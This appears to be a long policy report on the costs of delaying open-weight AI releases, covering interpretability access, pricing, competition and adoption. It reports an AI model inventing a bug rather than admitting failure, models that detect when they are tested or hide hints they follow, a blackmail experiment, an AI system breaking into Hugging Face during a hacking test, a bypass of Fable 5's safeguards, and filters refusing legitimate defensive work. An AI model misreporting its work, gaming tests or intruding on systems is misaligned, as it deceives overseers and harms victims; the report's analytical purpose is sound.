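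The evidence on evaluation awareness, meaning information in a model's activations that distinguishes tests from ordinary use, is harder to interpret. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports on probes for this information in four model families, including OpenAI's gpt-oss. The signal grew with model size along a regular curve, a power law, which supports studying small models and extrapolating to larger ones. But it also means that evaluation awareness, which can make safety tests misleading, is probably strongest in the large models that researchers are waiting for. A probe also shows only that the information is present. To find out whether a model uses it, researchers have to edit that model's activations, as Anthropic's team did.

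*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) applies a probe built from 203 pairs of test and non-test prompts to 11 models from three families. As the title states, the depth at which evaluation awareness is represented shifts as models grow, so someone who learned from a small model which layers to monitor could pick the wrong ones in a large model.

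Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, traced circuits, the groups of components that together carry out a task, in the Pythia and Qwen2.5 model families. The design of the attention mechanism mattered more than the number of weights, and one common design made the circuits more concentrated and stable. This is encouraging for anyone worried that large models are too complicated to study. In Qwen2.5, however, the circuit for recalling facts changed abruptly above a certain size and collapsed to a single bottleneck, which a researcher who had seen only the smaller models would have had no reason to expect.

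Models trained with a new method can behave in ways that earlier models do not. Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained the first public sparse autoencoders on DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-weight model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* describes attempts to steer R1 by turning features up or down. Steering worked only after R1 had begun its reasoning with a stock opening that restated the user's request. When the researchers turned some features up too far, R1 returned to its original behaviour before becoming incoherent. Goodfire had seen neither effect in non-reasoning models, though it had not yet studied the effects systematically. If they are general, suppressing dishonest answers in reasoning models may require different techniques. A smaller reasoning model might have shown the same effects, so R1's novelty is a stronger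 reason for early access to it than its size.

These results suggest that researchers lose most when the withheld model uses an architecture or training method not found in any model they can already download, and much less when it is a larger or slightly better version of a familiar design.

### Who can afford to study the largest models

*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) states that experiments on the largest models cost too much for most academic laboratories, even when the weights are open. If so, delaying the release of such a model would hold up research at few of these laboratories.

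The costs may be lower than that suggests. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes work on Kimi K2 Thinking, a Moonshot model with a trillion weights. To train a sparse autoencoder on it, the company needed activations from one layer for 3 billion word fragments, which came to about 33 terabytes after compression. Its software processed 14,000 fragments a second on a machine with eight graphics processors, so ten such machines could do the job in six hours. At an assumed rent of $3 per processor-hour, those 480 processor-hours would cost about $1,440, excluding storage and the training of the autoencoder.

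Engineering was the larger obstacle. Goodfire had to modify a high-speed program for running models so that it would record activations without slowing down. The company estimated that a simpler approach on the same hardware would have taken close to a week.

The Jacobian lens takes even less compute to fit. The reviewer's team fitted one to a Qwen model with 397 billion weights in about an hour on eight processors, using only four texts. It seemed to work reasonably well, although they did not check it thoroughly. A well-equipped group can also do the most compute-intensive work and share the results. Goodfire published its R1 autoencoders along with databases of the texts that most strongly activate each feature, so people who cannot run R1 can still study what the company found. Delaying the release of a giant model therefore also affects researchers who lack the hardware to run it.

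### What outsiders could repeat of Anthropic's work

Anthropic's July study shows what outsiders can and cannot do when they never get a model's weights. The company sent the reviewer an advance draft, and the reviewer and two trainees repeated several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. They averaged over 25 short texts instead of a thousand; Anthropic had found that ten worked almost as well.

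They also found that on ambiguous sentences, such as a line that might be prose or the start of a song, the lens showed Chinese expressions meaning "what does it mean" and "this sentence". This finding was not in the draft, and the reviewer calls it preliminary. When the team suppressed the directions for these expressions, the model got worse at working out the context. The lens can only show concepts that are a single entry in a model's vocabulary, and Qwen's vocabulary has many dense Chinese entries, which may be why the pattern was visible there.

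The method spread quickly after publication. Anthropic released reference code under a permissive licence, and Neuronpedia (2026), a public site for exploring the insides of models, let visitors apply the lens to Qwen. Other people uploaded fitted lenses for further open models, five in *jspace lenses* and eight in *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*. One reader of the review tested a lens on a small Qwen model trained to follow hidden hints without admitting it. The lens scored 0.746 at detecting the hidden behaviour, against 0.690 for a simple method based on word frequencies, but this lead was smaller than the margin the reader had set in advance. This was one informal test, but Anthropic's own paper doesn't compare the lens with word counts on this task, and the outsider who did so needed open weights.

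None of this lets outsiders check what Anthropic reports about Claude. They cannot repeat the blackmail experiment on Sonnet 4.5 or the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. In one case from that audit, the model failed to find a bug in some code and decided to invent one. The lens showed "panic" and then "fake" before any such word appeared in the text. Outsiders also cannot compare the production models with the versions from before Anthropic trained them to act as assistants.

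Interpretability methods spread through papers and code, and outsiders can develop them on whatever weights they have. But they need a model's own weights to check facts about that model, so a delayed release delays those checks. Outsiders never get to check such facts about Claude, because its weights are not published.

### A delay in another science

Structural biologists had a similar dispute over AlphaFold 3, a model from Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs that predicts the shapes of proteins and the molecules attached to them. In May 2024 the journal *Nature* published the paper without the code or the weights. Scientists could use a web server, but DeepMind limited the number of daily predictions and the molecules they could include. More than a thousand people signed a letter protesting that readers could not properly test or build on the work. DeepMind soon promised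 a release for academic use within six months. On 11 November it published the code and began to supply the weights to academics on request.

The American start-up Chai Discovery released its own model of the same kind in September, four months after the paper and before the official release. The Chinese companies Baidu and ByteDance also produced versions before or around the time of the official release.

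The AlphaFold 3 episode shows that scientists can find hosted access inadequate even when the hosted model works well, and that others can build substitutes within months when the method is published. It does not show how much research the delay prevented. It is also an imperfect guide to language models, which usually cost far more to train and whose developers seldom describe the training in enough detail for anyone to repeat it. AlphaFold 3's weights came out 187 days after the paper, a wait 17 times as long as the one for Kimi K3's weights.

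The reproductions shortened the delay for biologists, who were using the model as a tool and could get their predictions from a different one. Reproduction does little for an interpretability researcher who wants to know why a particular model behaves as it does, because the reproduced model has different weights.

### Access during the wait

Some of the loss is avoidable, because researchers can have access before the public does. A period of closed access before the release already lets them prompt the model. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that ordinary prompting is the minimum access an informative audit requires. Prompting shows how the system actually behaves, works for any architecture, and carries less risk of leaks than deeper access. If the release is postponed without early access, researchers cannot even prompt the model.

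Remote white-box access goes further by letting researchers run their own code on the machine that holds the weights and receive the results, without being able to copy the weights. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a project led from Northeastern University with funding from the US National Science Foundation, offers this for large open-weight models, which helps researchers who lack hardware. But because NDIF serves models whose weights are already public, researchers would have this access during a delay only if the developer gave NDIF the withheld weights or ran a similar service.

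Casper and colleagues point out that some results, such as the products of weights and activations, can let a user reconstruct the weights. If the developer blocks all such results, some experiments become impossible, and nobody has yet designed a service that is flexible, comprehensive and secure. They mention that researchers could instead develop their experiments on a mock model and submit the finished code to run on the real one, or work in a secure room at the developer's offices, much as nuclear inspectors visit plants.

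A remote service can also close. Goodfire once offered an API for reading and steering the features of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, but had withdrawn it by February 2026, according to a notice on the company's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*. Researchers who relied on the API could still download Llama and build their own tools, whereas their work would have stopped if Meta had withheld the weights.

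Hosted fine-tuning is easier to offer but much narrower. The OpenAI service that the CSET team examined accepted a file of up to 512 megabytes and let users set a handful of training parameters. It reported the model's error on the training and validation data and its accuracy on the training text. A researcher could use it to deliberately train a model to misbehave, if the host allowed that, but could not see what had changed inside the model or test a new training method.

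Early access for chosen organisations may or may not include the weights. Thinking Machines Lab gave four organisations early access to Inkling for testing. FAR.AI tested whether it would help with weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research tested for scheming, sabotage and evaluation awareness. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users. Arrangements like this can cover the most urgent questions, but the developer decides who takes part and often which questions they ask. Confidentiality agreements reduce the risk of leaks but can stop testers from publishing. The reader who compared the Jacobian lens with word frequencies needed nobody's permission, and a developer choosing trusted testers would probably not have thought of that person.

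### Findings that come too late

Researchers are usually told that a delay of a few weeks hardly matters because projects take months, and for many projects this is true. A team that knows the release date in advance can book computing time, write its code on an older model and use the hosted service to look for behaviour worth investigating. It loses only the time it cannot fill with such preparation.

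The reply is weaker for quick checks. A group that can fit a lens in an hour might publish its first warnings within days of a release, so an 11-day delay could last longer than the work itself. But some of those warnings are for people who plan to download the weights, and they are no worse protected if the warning and the download both come 11 days later. The delay reduces protection for people already using the hosted service and for those who will use the next model.

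A short delay in releasing weights can have a large effect if it pushes a finding past the deadline for changing the developer's next model. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and its successor, K3.1 Pro, on 23 October. Suppose that an outside study of K3 takes 60 days once the weights are available, and that Moonshot can change K3.1 Pro until 23 September, 30 days before launch. If Moonshot had published K3's weights on the first day, the study would have ended on 14 September, in time to influence K3.1 Pro. Because the weights came 11 days later, the study would end on 25 September and could influence only the model after K3.1 Pro.

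Most studies would not end so close to a deadline. If a developer launches a model every 99 days and studies finish at random times, an 11-day delay causes one finding in nine to miss a release it would otherwise have informed. The other eight arrive later but inform the same release. With a 180-day delay, every finding misses at least one release, and about four in five miss two. The actual loss will be smaller, because developers ignore some outside findings and discover some of the same flaws in their own tests.

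Outside researchers can influence whether and how a developer publishes a particular set of weights only if they have access to those weights beforehand. Immediate publication prevents this because their work begins after the release, which cannot be reversed. A delay without early access also prevents it, and makes them wait longer to start. If outsiders can run white-box tests during the delay, and the developer is prepared to act on the results, they can contribute more to the safety of that release than they could without a delay.

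## The cost to competition between AI companies

When a developer releases a model's weights, other companies can sell access to the model, customers of closed models gain an alternative, and other developers can build on it. A period of closed access before the release delays part of this competition, and postponing the model itself delays all of it.

### How released weights lower prices

Companies that host AI models charge by the token, a word or part of a word that a model reads or writes. The developer of a closed model decides who may host it and can charge well above the cost of running it. If the weights are public and the licence allows it, any company with suitable computers can sell access to the same model without paying the developer. A host that charges much more than the running cost then risks losing customers to a cheaper one.

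*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) compares two models on sale in 2025. Only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft sold the closed GPT-5, while 16 hosts sold DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Extra sellers make little difference to competition if the developer controls the price. Five providers offered Claude Sonnet 4, a closed Anthropic model, and all charged the same.

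Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, counted the hosts on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes software developers' requests to them. The number grew from 27 in November 2024 to 90 in December 2025, and most of the new hosts served open models. But in the 30 days to 6 December 2025, 137 open models had a single host and only 14 had ten or more. If no rival would have hosted a model, delaying its release does not deprive customers of price competition between hosts.

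Customers can also use an open model to bargain with a closed developer without adopting it, because the developer may lose their business if it overcharges them. In the economic model in Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?*, customers who get little value from AI move to the cheap open model, and those who get the most stay with the premium one. The closed developer does best by cutting prices for the customers in between, who might otherwise leave.

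Competition from other hosts also limits what the developer of an open model can charge. According to Mozilla, DeepSeek raised its prices for output tokens in August 2026, to several times their previous level for some models. Another host can continue to offer the same model at a lower price if its own costs are low enough.

Other developers can turn a model's released weights into competing products. Meta announced its first Llama model in February 2023 and offered the weights only to approved researchers and officials. The weights leaked a week later, and that July Meta let anyone download Llama 2. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) credits these releases with prompting many variants by other developers.

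### What a closed window suspends

A model whose open-weight release is delayed competes with closed models from the first day, but until the weights are released, its developer is the only seller. No other host can offer the model at a lower price, and no other company can build on the weights.

A simplified example shows who bears the cost. Suppose the developer charges $2 per million tokens and sells 10 billion tokens a day. Rival hosts would charge $1, which just covers their costs, and customers would then buy twice as many tokens. If customers spend the same total at any price in between, they lose the following amount each day:

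$$\int_1^2 \frac{20{,}000}{p}\,dp = 20{,}000 \ln 2 \approx 13{,}900 \text{ dollars}$$

Customers pay $10,000 of this daily loss to the developer, as an extra dollar on each million tokens they buy. The other $3,900 is the value of the uses they give up because of the higher price, and nobody receives it. Over 11 days, customers lose about $152,000, of which the developer collects $110,000.

The assumption about spending roughly matches the estimate by Demirer and colleagues that a 1 per cent price rise by one host cuts its sales by slightly more than 1 per cent. Some of those lost sales go to other hosts of the same model, so demand for the model as a whole probably responds less to price. If so, an even larger share of the customers' loss goes to the developer.

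The example also assumes that the developer can charge twice the running cost, which may be difficult if customers can easily choose another model. Mistral was the only seller of Large 4 in October 2026, yet it reportedly sold the preview at half price.

A developer may also be unable to serve everyone who wants its model, as happened to Moonshot with Kimi K3. If any customers Moonshot turned away chose a closed model instead, that model's maker gained business it might not otherwise have won.

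During a postponement, customers cannot even use the new model as a bargaining tool, so closed developers face one competitor fewer until its release.

### The price of Mistral Large 4

Mistral Large 4 is weak evidence that a release lowers prices. Mistral reportedly set the price at release, on 29 October, at half the preview's price, but preview customers were already getting a 50 per cent discount.

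Preview customers paid half the full preview price. If the reported halving is measured from the full price, they pay the same after release. They save money only if it is measured from the discounted price, which would make the new price a quarter of the full preview price.

Even if there was a real cut, releasing the weights may not have caused it, because the model also changed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reports that Mistral trained the model for three more weeks after the preview, which improved its coding and cyber-defence scores. The finished weights may therefore not have existed on 6 October, and some of the 23 days may have been ordinary development time.

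Mistral's licence also limits the competition that might have lowered the price. *Mistral Large 4* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes it as an adapted form of the permissive MIT licence that lets companies use the model freely unless they sell hosting, so the release did not automatically create rival sellers. A better test would track the price of one unchanged version before and after independent hosts began selling it, and compare that price with those of similar models over the same weeks.

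### What buyers save through open models

Nagle and Yue used OpenRouter data from May to September 2025 to compare the prices of open and closed models. Weighted by use, the average price per million tokens was $1.86 for closed models and $0.23 for open ones, or 87 per cent less. The open models scored about 90 per cent as high as the closed ones on a test of graduate-level science. Demirer and colleagues also found that open models were about 87 per cent cheaper than closed ones with the same score on a general index.

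Both studies measure openness in general rather than delay. A new open model would not necessarily have saved its users 87 per cent, since many would otherwise have used an older open model that was also cheap.

Customers also pass up many savings. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 235B beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on tests of science and coding at about a tenth of the price, yet customers used GPT-4.1 far more. Nagle and Yue estimate that buyers across the market could have saved about $24.8 billion in 2025 by switching from closed models to open ones that were better and cheaper. This figure is a poor measure of the cost of a delay, because buyers passed up these savings even when the weights were public. Some buyers had reasons that are missing from the data, such as the cost of switching or distrust of a foreign supplier.

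A less prominent estimate in the same paper is more useful. Nagle and Yue estimated that users of open models would have paid $350 million to $1.23 billion more over the year if no open models had existed and they had switched to the cheapest closed model that was at least as good. Spread evenly over the year, that is $12 million to $40 million for 12 days without any open models. Delaying one model would have cost users less on the same assumptions, because the other open models would have remained available.

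The calculation assumes that prices for closed models stay fixed, but they might rise without open competitors. It also leaves out fine-tuned models and models that people run on their own computers. OpenRouter handled just under 1 per cent of the market, and its customers are unusually willing to try different models, so extrapolating from its data to the whole market is risky.

It is harder to tell whether open models force closed developers to cut prices. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of a closed model changed in only 1.8 per cent of weekly observations, against 5.5 per cent for open models. Closed models mostly kept their launch prices, and their successors often cost about the same while doing more. Competition from open models may therefore give customers better closed models for the same price, but competition between closed developers could have the same effect. Business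 Standard (2026) reports Mozilla's view that open models caused much of a fiftyfold fall in the price of GPT-4-level performance over three years. The size of the fall does not show how much of it would have happened anyway through better chips and software.

The two Mozilla figures that Krikorian cites, about a third of AI use and 4 per cent of revenue, may not come from the same estimate. Business Standard describes the one-third figure as a share of tokens on OpenRouter, while the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* quotes Mozilla's report as giving 20 per cent of use and 4 per cent of revenue. Nagle and Yue had found nearly the same shares as the Initiative quotes in 2025, with 20.67 per cent of use and 4.18 per cent of revenue.

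The choice of pair changes the price difference that the figures imply. With 20 per cent of tokens and 4 per cent of revenue, an open token costs about a sixth as much as a closed one:

$$\frac{4/20}{96/80} = \frac{1}{6}$$

With a third of tokens, the result would be a twelfth. The sixth agrees with the prices that Nagle and Yue observed.

The shares have also moved since then. Tunguz's *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* puts open models at 69.1 per cent of OpenRouter tokens in an undated snapshot. Mozilla's figures describe how widely people use open models and how little money the models bring in, but they do not measure how a delay affects either.

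### Whether a delay entrenches incumbents

Critics of delays argue that every week without a new open model gives established companies another week to sell at high prices and sign up customers. This applies most clearly to delays required by law, because a rule that made developers hold back weights for 30 days would not burden a company that never publishes them. For Moonshot, 30 days would be almost a third of the 99 days between Kimi K3 and its successor. Some developers might respond by keeping their models closed permanently.

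Defenders of such a rule can answer that nobody can withdraw open weights once they are released. That may justify stricter treatment of open models, but it does not remove the effect on competition. Amodei proposes mandatory tests for both open and closed models, which would spread the burden more evenly.

If open models trail closed ones by four months, a 30-day rule would make customers who need the weights wait about a quarter longer. The open developer could still compete for other customers during the 30 days if the law allows hosted access.

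Moonshot and Mistral could earn money from their hosted services while they waited to release their weights, but some developers have no such service. A Swiss public consortium, for example, trained a model on public supercomputers and published its weights, data and code. If such a group cannot afford to run a service for the public, a rule meant to delay only the weights would postpone its whole release.

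The main economic argument for voluntarily delaying an open-weight release is the income a developer can earn as the model's only seller. Open developers do much of the costly work of training a model, then share the hosting revenue with companies that did none of it. In one week of September 2025, all sales of DeepSeek's models through OpenRouter came to about $76,000, compared with $2.7 million for Anthropic's. A short period as the only seller could help an open developer pay for its next model, and a stronger open developer would put more pressure on closed ones later. But competition benefits only if the developer spends the money on further open models.

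Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, offer some evidence on how open developers recover their costs. The University of Florida economists studied 95 open-weight models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI between July 2023 and October 2025. They scored each model's openness from 0 to 1, based on factors such as its licence and how much the developer disclosed about the training data. They also counted how many developers on Hugging Face had built on each one.

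Jamison and Yu then built a mathematical model in which a company chooses how open to be by weighing the costs against two kinds of benefit. It can earn money immediately, for example by selling related services. It can also learn from people who adapt its model and use those lessons to improve the next one. Jamison and Yu estimated that the immediate benefits covered less than half of the immediate costs, so the companies' choices made sense only if they expected larger gains later.

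This supports the claim that open developers need a way to pay for the early period, but it does not show that a closed window is a good way to do so. Every model in the sample already had public weights, so the study measures degrees of openness and not the effect of a delay. Its results are more relevant to restrictive licences than to the weeks before a release.

A window also postpones the learning that Jamison and Yu consider valuable, though the effect is probably small. They estimate that 100 more developers building on a model raise its successor's quality score by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average model had about 23 such developers in a month. If a 12-day delay lost it nine of them, its successor's score would be about 0.0045 lower.

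The estimates are shaky. Jamison and Yu first assumed that a company's immediate gain from each adopter was 2.5, and used that value to work out the costs of openness. When they then used those costs to estimate the immediate gain, they got 0.03, about 80 times less. They could not reconcile the two values by repeating the procedure, because the results became numerically unstable. The finding about learning comes from only 62 pairs of successive models. Open developers are plausibly investing for the future, but the study cannot show how much a few weeks of exclusive sales are worth to them.

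### Licences that outlast the wait

A closed window ends on a known date or soon after, but a licence can restrict rival hosts for as long as the model is in use. If customers use Large 4 for a year from its preview, the 23-day window covers about 6 per cent of that time, and Mistral's licence restricts hosting companies for the rest.

The restriction still allows some competition. A company with enough hardware can run Large 4 for its own use, which limits what Mistral can charge it. Other developers can build on the weights. Hosting companies can negotiate with Mistral, but Mistral may refuse or charge a fee that they must pass on to their customers. Large 4 could then be sold much as Claude Sonnet 4 is, by several sellers with no real competition on price.

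Mistral has used both looser and tighter terms. It published the previous model in the series, Large 3, under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence that lets anyone host it. Another Mistral licence excludes any company with more than $20 million in monthly revenue, even from internal use. Cornelißen considers the Large 4 terms more generous than many people had feared.

Someone who objects to a three-week delay because it blocks rival hosts should object more strongly to a licence that blocks them for a year. A developer that releases weights under a permissive licence after a few weeks may do more for price competition than one that releases them under a restrictive licence on the first day.

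### What large companies gain from open releases

A delay hurts some large companies as well as small challengers. Chip makers and cloud companies, several of which signed Microsoft's letter, profit from open models. Microsoft offers Mistral Large 3 on its Azure cloud alongside closed models, so it can earn money whichever kind a customer chooses. Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia processors and published a compressed version for Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

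Of the four developers that Jamison and Yu examined separately, only Alibaba showed a clear immediate gain from openness. Alibaba sells access to its Qwen models through its own cloud business, which may explain the result. Meta reasoned similarly in 2024, when it said that "selling access to AI models isn't our business model". A free model can weaken competitors that depend on selling access.

Open weights can therefore reduce the power of companies that make models while increasing the power of those that supply computing. A writer at Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, expects a few companies to keep control of the most advanced closed models, much as a few companies dominate the cloud market today. He expects open models to create more value overall, but expects the revenue to be spread across many businesses. If he is right, delaying open weights takes business from a wide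 range of companies, including some of the world's largest.

### Whether open weights slow investment

The policy analyst Dean Ball reportedly argues that open weights slow investment in AI. A company may spend billions of dollars on a better model because it expects to charge a high price for it. If an open model soon matches it and hosts sell access for little more than the cost of running it, the company has less time to recover its money and less reason to spend it.

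Artzi's *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* raises a related concern about distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If open developers rely heavily on this method, closed companies are paying for much of the open developers' progress.

So far, open models have not stopped closed developers from earning most of the money or investors from paying for more computers. Closed models took about 96 per cent of the revenue in Nagle and Yue's data, and they cite an estimate of $520 billion for spending on AI infrastructure in 2025. Investment might have been higher without open models, so these figures do not rule out an effect on investment, but they make a severe one unlikely, at least up to 2025.

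Björkegren used long-term US government bond yields to look for signs of what investors expect from open and closed models. These yields are the annual returns investors receive for lending to the government. He examined them around 23 open and 24 closed releases between late 2022 and 2025. From 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after it, yields typically fell by about 0.1 percentage points around closed releases and rose by about the same amount around open ones.

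One possible explanation is that open models lead many companies to borrow for their own AI projects, which would push yields up. That would count against the claim that open weights reduce investment overall, though they could still discourage spending on the most advanced models. But Björkegren also considers other explanations, including that the release dates coincided by chance with unrelated market movements. In some of his tests, the rise in yields around open releases was hard to distinguish from the existing trend.

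His study compares open and closed releases but does not measure the effect of delaying the weights. He dates releases by their announcement, and Kimi K3's weights came out only 11 days after its announcement. Both dates would fall within the same 15-trading-day period, so their effects would be hard to separate with his method in a case like this.

Even if Ball is right, a short delay would do little to restore the incentive to invest. If closed developers have a four-month lead, delaying the release of a matching model's weights by 12 days lengthens that lead by about a tenth, and only among customers who need the weights.

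## The cost to smaller firms and poorer countries

A firm that only needs a model to do a job can usually use the developer's hosted service, so it loses little from a delay in releasing the weights, though it may pay more. Firms and public bodies lose more when hosted access does not meet their needs. Some are not allowed to send their data to an outside company. Others need to adapt the model to a task or language, protect themselves against its withdrawal, or do legitimate work that the provider's filters block.

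### Needs that hosted access does not meet

| Need | Why hosted access may fail | What the adopter can use during a closed window |
|---|---|---|
| Keep data in-house | The provider receives every prompt | An older or smaller downloadable model |
| Adapt the model | The provider may not sell fine-tuning, or may keep the adapted model | An earlier downloadable model, while preparing training data for the new one |
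| Guard against withdrawal | The provider or a government can end access | The hosted service, with a replacement ready |
| Do work that filters refuse | A filter may not distinguish a defender from an attacker | Vetted access, a host with looser filters or an older downloadable model |

The first need can become pressing for reasons unrelated to the customer. According to the Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese*, a federal judge in New York ordered OpenAI in January 2026 to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, to news organisations suing it. OpenAI had the conversations because they were on its servers. A firm that runs a model itself holds such records itself, although a court can order it to produce them too.

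In January 2026, the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced Horizon 1000, a 50-million-dollar plan to bring AI tools to 1,000 African clinics by 2028, starting in Rwanda. ICTworks' *Twenty Finance Ministers Have Leverage. One Does Not*, a critical commentary, points out that OpenAI normally processes prompts in the United States unless a customer pays for another region, and that the public documents don't show which applies here. They also don't show who would keep a model adapted to Rwandan patients, or who would pay for its use after the programme ends. With downloaded weights, the health ministry could keep both the records and the adapted model. Because it would need the model for years, waiting 12 days for the weights would matter far less than never getting them.

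Open weights don't solve every problem with sensitive data. Mozilla notes that closed services usually come with the security and health-privacy certifications that customers ask for. In its survey of 1,411 developers, 26 per cent named security, privacy or compliance as an obstacle to using open models, as did 39 per cent of those in South Asia. A small clinic without security staff may protect patient data better with a certified service than on its own server.

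### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 an AI system broke into Hugging Face, the site where most developers publish their model weights. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attacker uploaded a dataset rigged to run commands on one of the company's machines, stole credentials and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. The company detected the intrusion through monitoring that used a language model to sort alarms.

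The security team then had to use a log of more than 17,000 actions to work out what the attacker had done. It first sent the log to leading models through commercial APIs, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands. The models included Claude Opus and Fable, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

The team switched to GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own hardware, so the stolen credentials listed in the records stayed on the company's systems during the analysis. It used the model to reconstruct the timeline, identify the credentials the attacker had touched and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. The team had already begun containing the damage when OpenAI contacted Hugging Face. OpenAI had discovered that its own models had carried out the attack during a test of their hacking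 ability.

This one case shows that filters can block legitimate work in an emergency and that a downloadable model can do that work, but not how often this happens. It also doesn't show that the team needed GLM-5.2 in particular, because nobody ran the same records through an older or smaller model. The estimate of hours instead of days compares the work with ordinary practice, not with the same work done on a hosted model whose filters allowed it.

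Hugging Face is also an unusual victim because it has suitable hardware, staff who run large models every day and a business built on open models. A reader commenting on the disclosure asked whether Qwen 3.6 27B, which is about a hundredth the size of Kimi K3, would have been enough for a company with less hardware. That is the more important question for small firms, but nobody who replied reported testing this.

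A provider could also meet part of the need without publishing weights. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's Trusted Access programme lets vetted security teams use its models with fewer restrictions, and that Hugging Face joined after the attack. If Hugging Face had joined earlier, it might have avoided some of the refusals, but it would still have had to send the stolen credentials to another company. Filters also vary between hosts. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) includes a developer's unverified claim that Kimi K3 fixed bugs that other hosted models had refused to work on. Moonshot had not yet released K3's weights, so if the claim is true, a hosted model with looser filters was enough for that work.

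Hugging Face itself wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised other companies to prepare for an attack by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves. Soni and Singh report that some analysts also warned against using the incident to argue for looser American safeguards.

GLM-5.2 had come out only the month before. If Z.ai had held back the weights for two weeks, the team would probably still have had them in time. After a two-month delay, it would have had to use an older model, such as DeepSeek's V4, which might or might not have been good enough. An organisation that follows Hugging Face's advice will always have some model ready. A delay harms it only if an attack comes before the new weights are released, and only to the extent that the older model handles the attack worse.

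### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of cyberdefence partners. Three days later, neither model was available. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the US government had ordered the company to block access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

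CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the order did not cover American users. Anthropic shut both models off for everyone, including Americans, because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available.

The reason was a report from Amazon researchers who had found a way round Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the finding was minor. In the company's tests, weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same code. This account comes from the company the order affected, and the government's letter to Anthropic did not explain the security concern in detail.

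The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension. Some American organisations had already regained access to Mythos after an approval on 26 June. Customers who used Fable through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's clouds waited longer. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) gives a rounder figure, as does DW, which put the suspension at about three weeks.

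When Fable came back, Anthropic had trained a new filter for it that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also stopped harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. A customer of a hosted service can therefore lose the version it tested even when the service keeps the same name.

By the substitute test, the damage was modest, because customers could switch to Opus 4.8 and lost only the difference between the two models for 19 days. Few can have come to depend on Fable in the three days it had been available. The same order would do far more harm to a hospital that had spent a year fitting its procedures around one model. According to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), three providers account for about 88 per cent of American companies' AI use through APIs, so one order could affect many organisations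 at once. The author works for Reflection, which develops open models, and has an interest in that argument.

One government could end foreign users' access within hours. *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI*, an editorial in India's Hindustan Times, values open weights because they end the dependence on a single supplier "that lets one government switch off national capability overnight". It also calls the risks of release real.

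No order can remove a model from computers that already hold a copy. Renting an open-weight model from an American host gives less protection, because a government could order the host to stop, but the customer could then move to a host in another country. Customers have neither option until the weights are released. During that window, an adopter who worries about withdrawal can test the hosted version and prepare to use it, but would be unwise to depend on it. This adopter therefore goes without the use of the model for the whole window. Customers would lose much more if the developer cancelled the release after they had already built systems that relied on it.

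### AI use in poorer countries

Opponents of delay often say it hurts poorer countries most. People there do use AI less. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts use above 50 per cent of the population in some countries and probably below 10 per cent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Microsoft (2026) uses anonymised data from its products to estimate use in the wealthier countries it calls the Global North and in the rest, the Global South. Campus Technology's *Global AI Use Rises as Adoption Gap Continues to Widen* (2026) gives the latest figures.

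| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 |

The gap is widening in percentage points, but the ratio has barely changed. People in the North were 1.75 times as likely to use AI at the start of the period and 1.79 times as likely at the end. Microsoft adjusts its data for differences in devices, internet access and population. The estimates are probably least reliable where most people go online by phone and few use Microsoft products.

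Use of generative AI also varies widely within Africa. The African news site iAfrica reports from the same Microsoft data that 23.1 per cent of working-age South Africans used it in early 2026, compared with about 15 per cent in Namibia and Botswana, 14.8 per cent in Egypt and 10.1 per cent in Nigeria. All five countries exceed the 10 per cent that Bengio and colleagues consider likely for much of the continent, though the two sources may count users differently.

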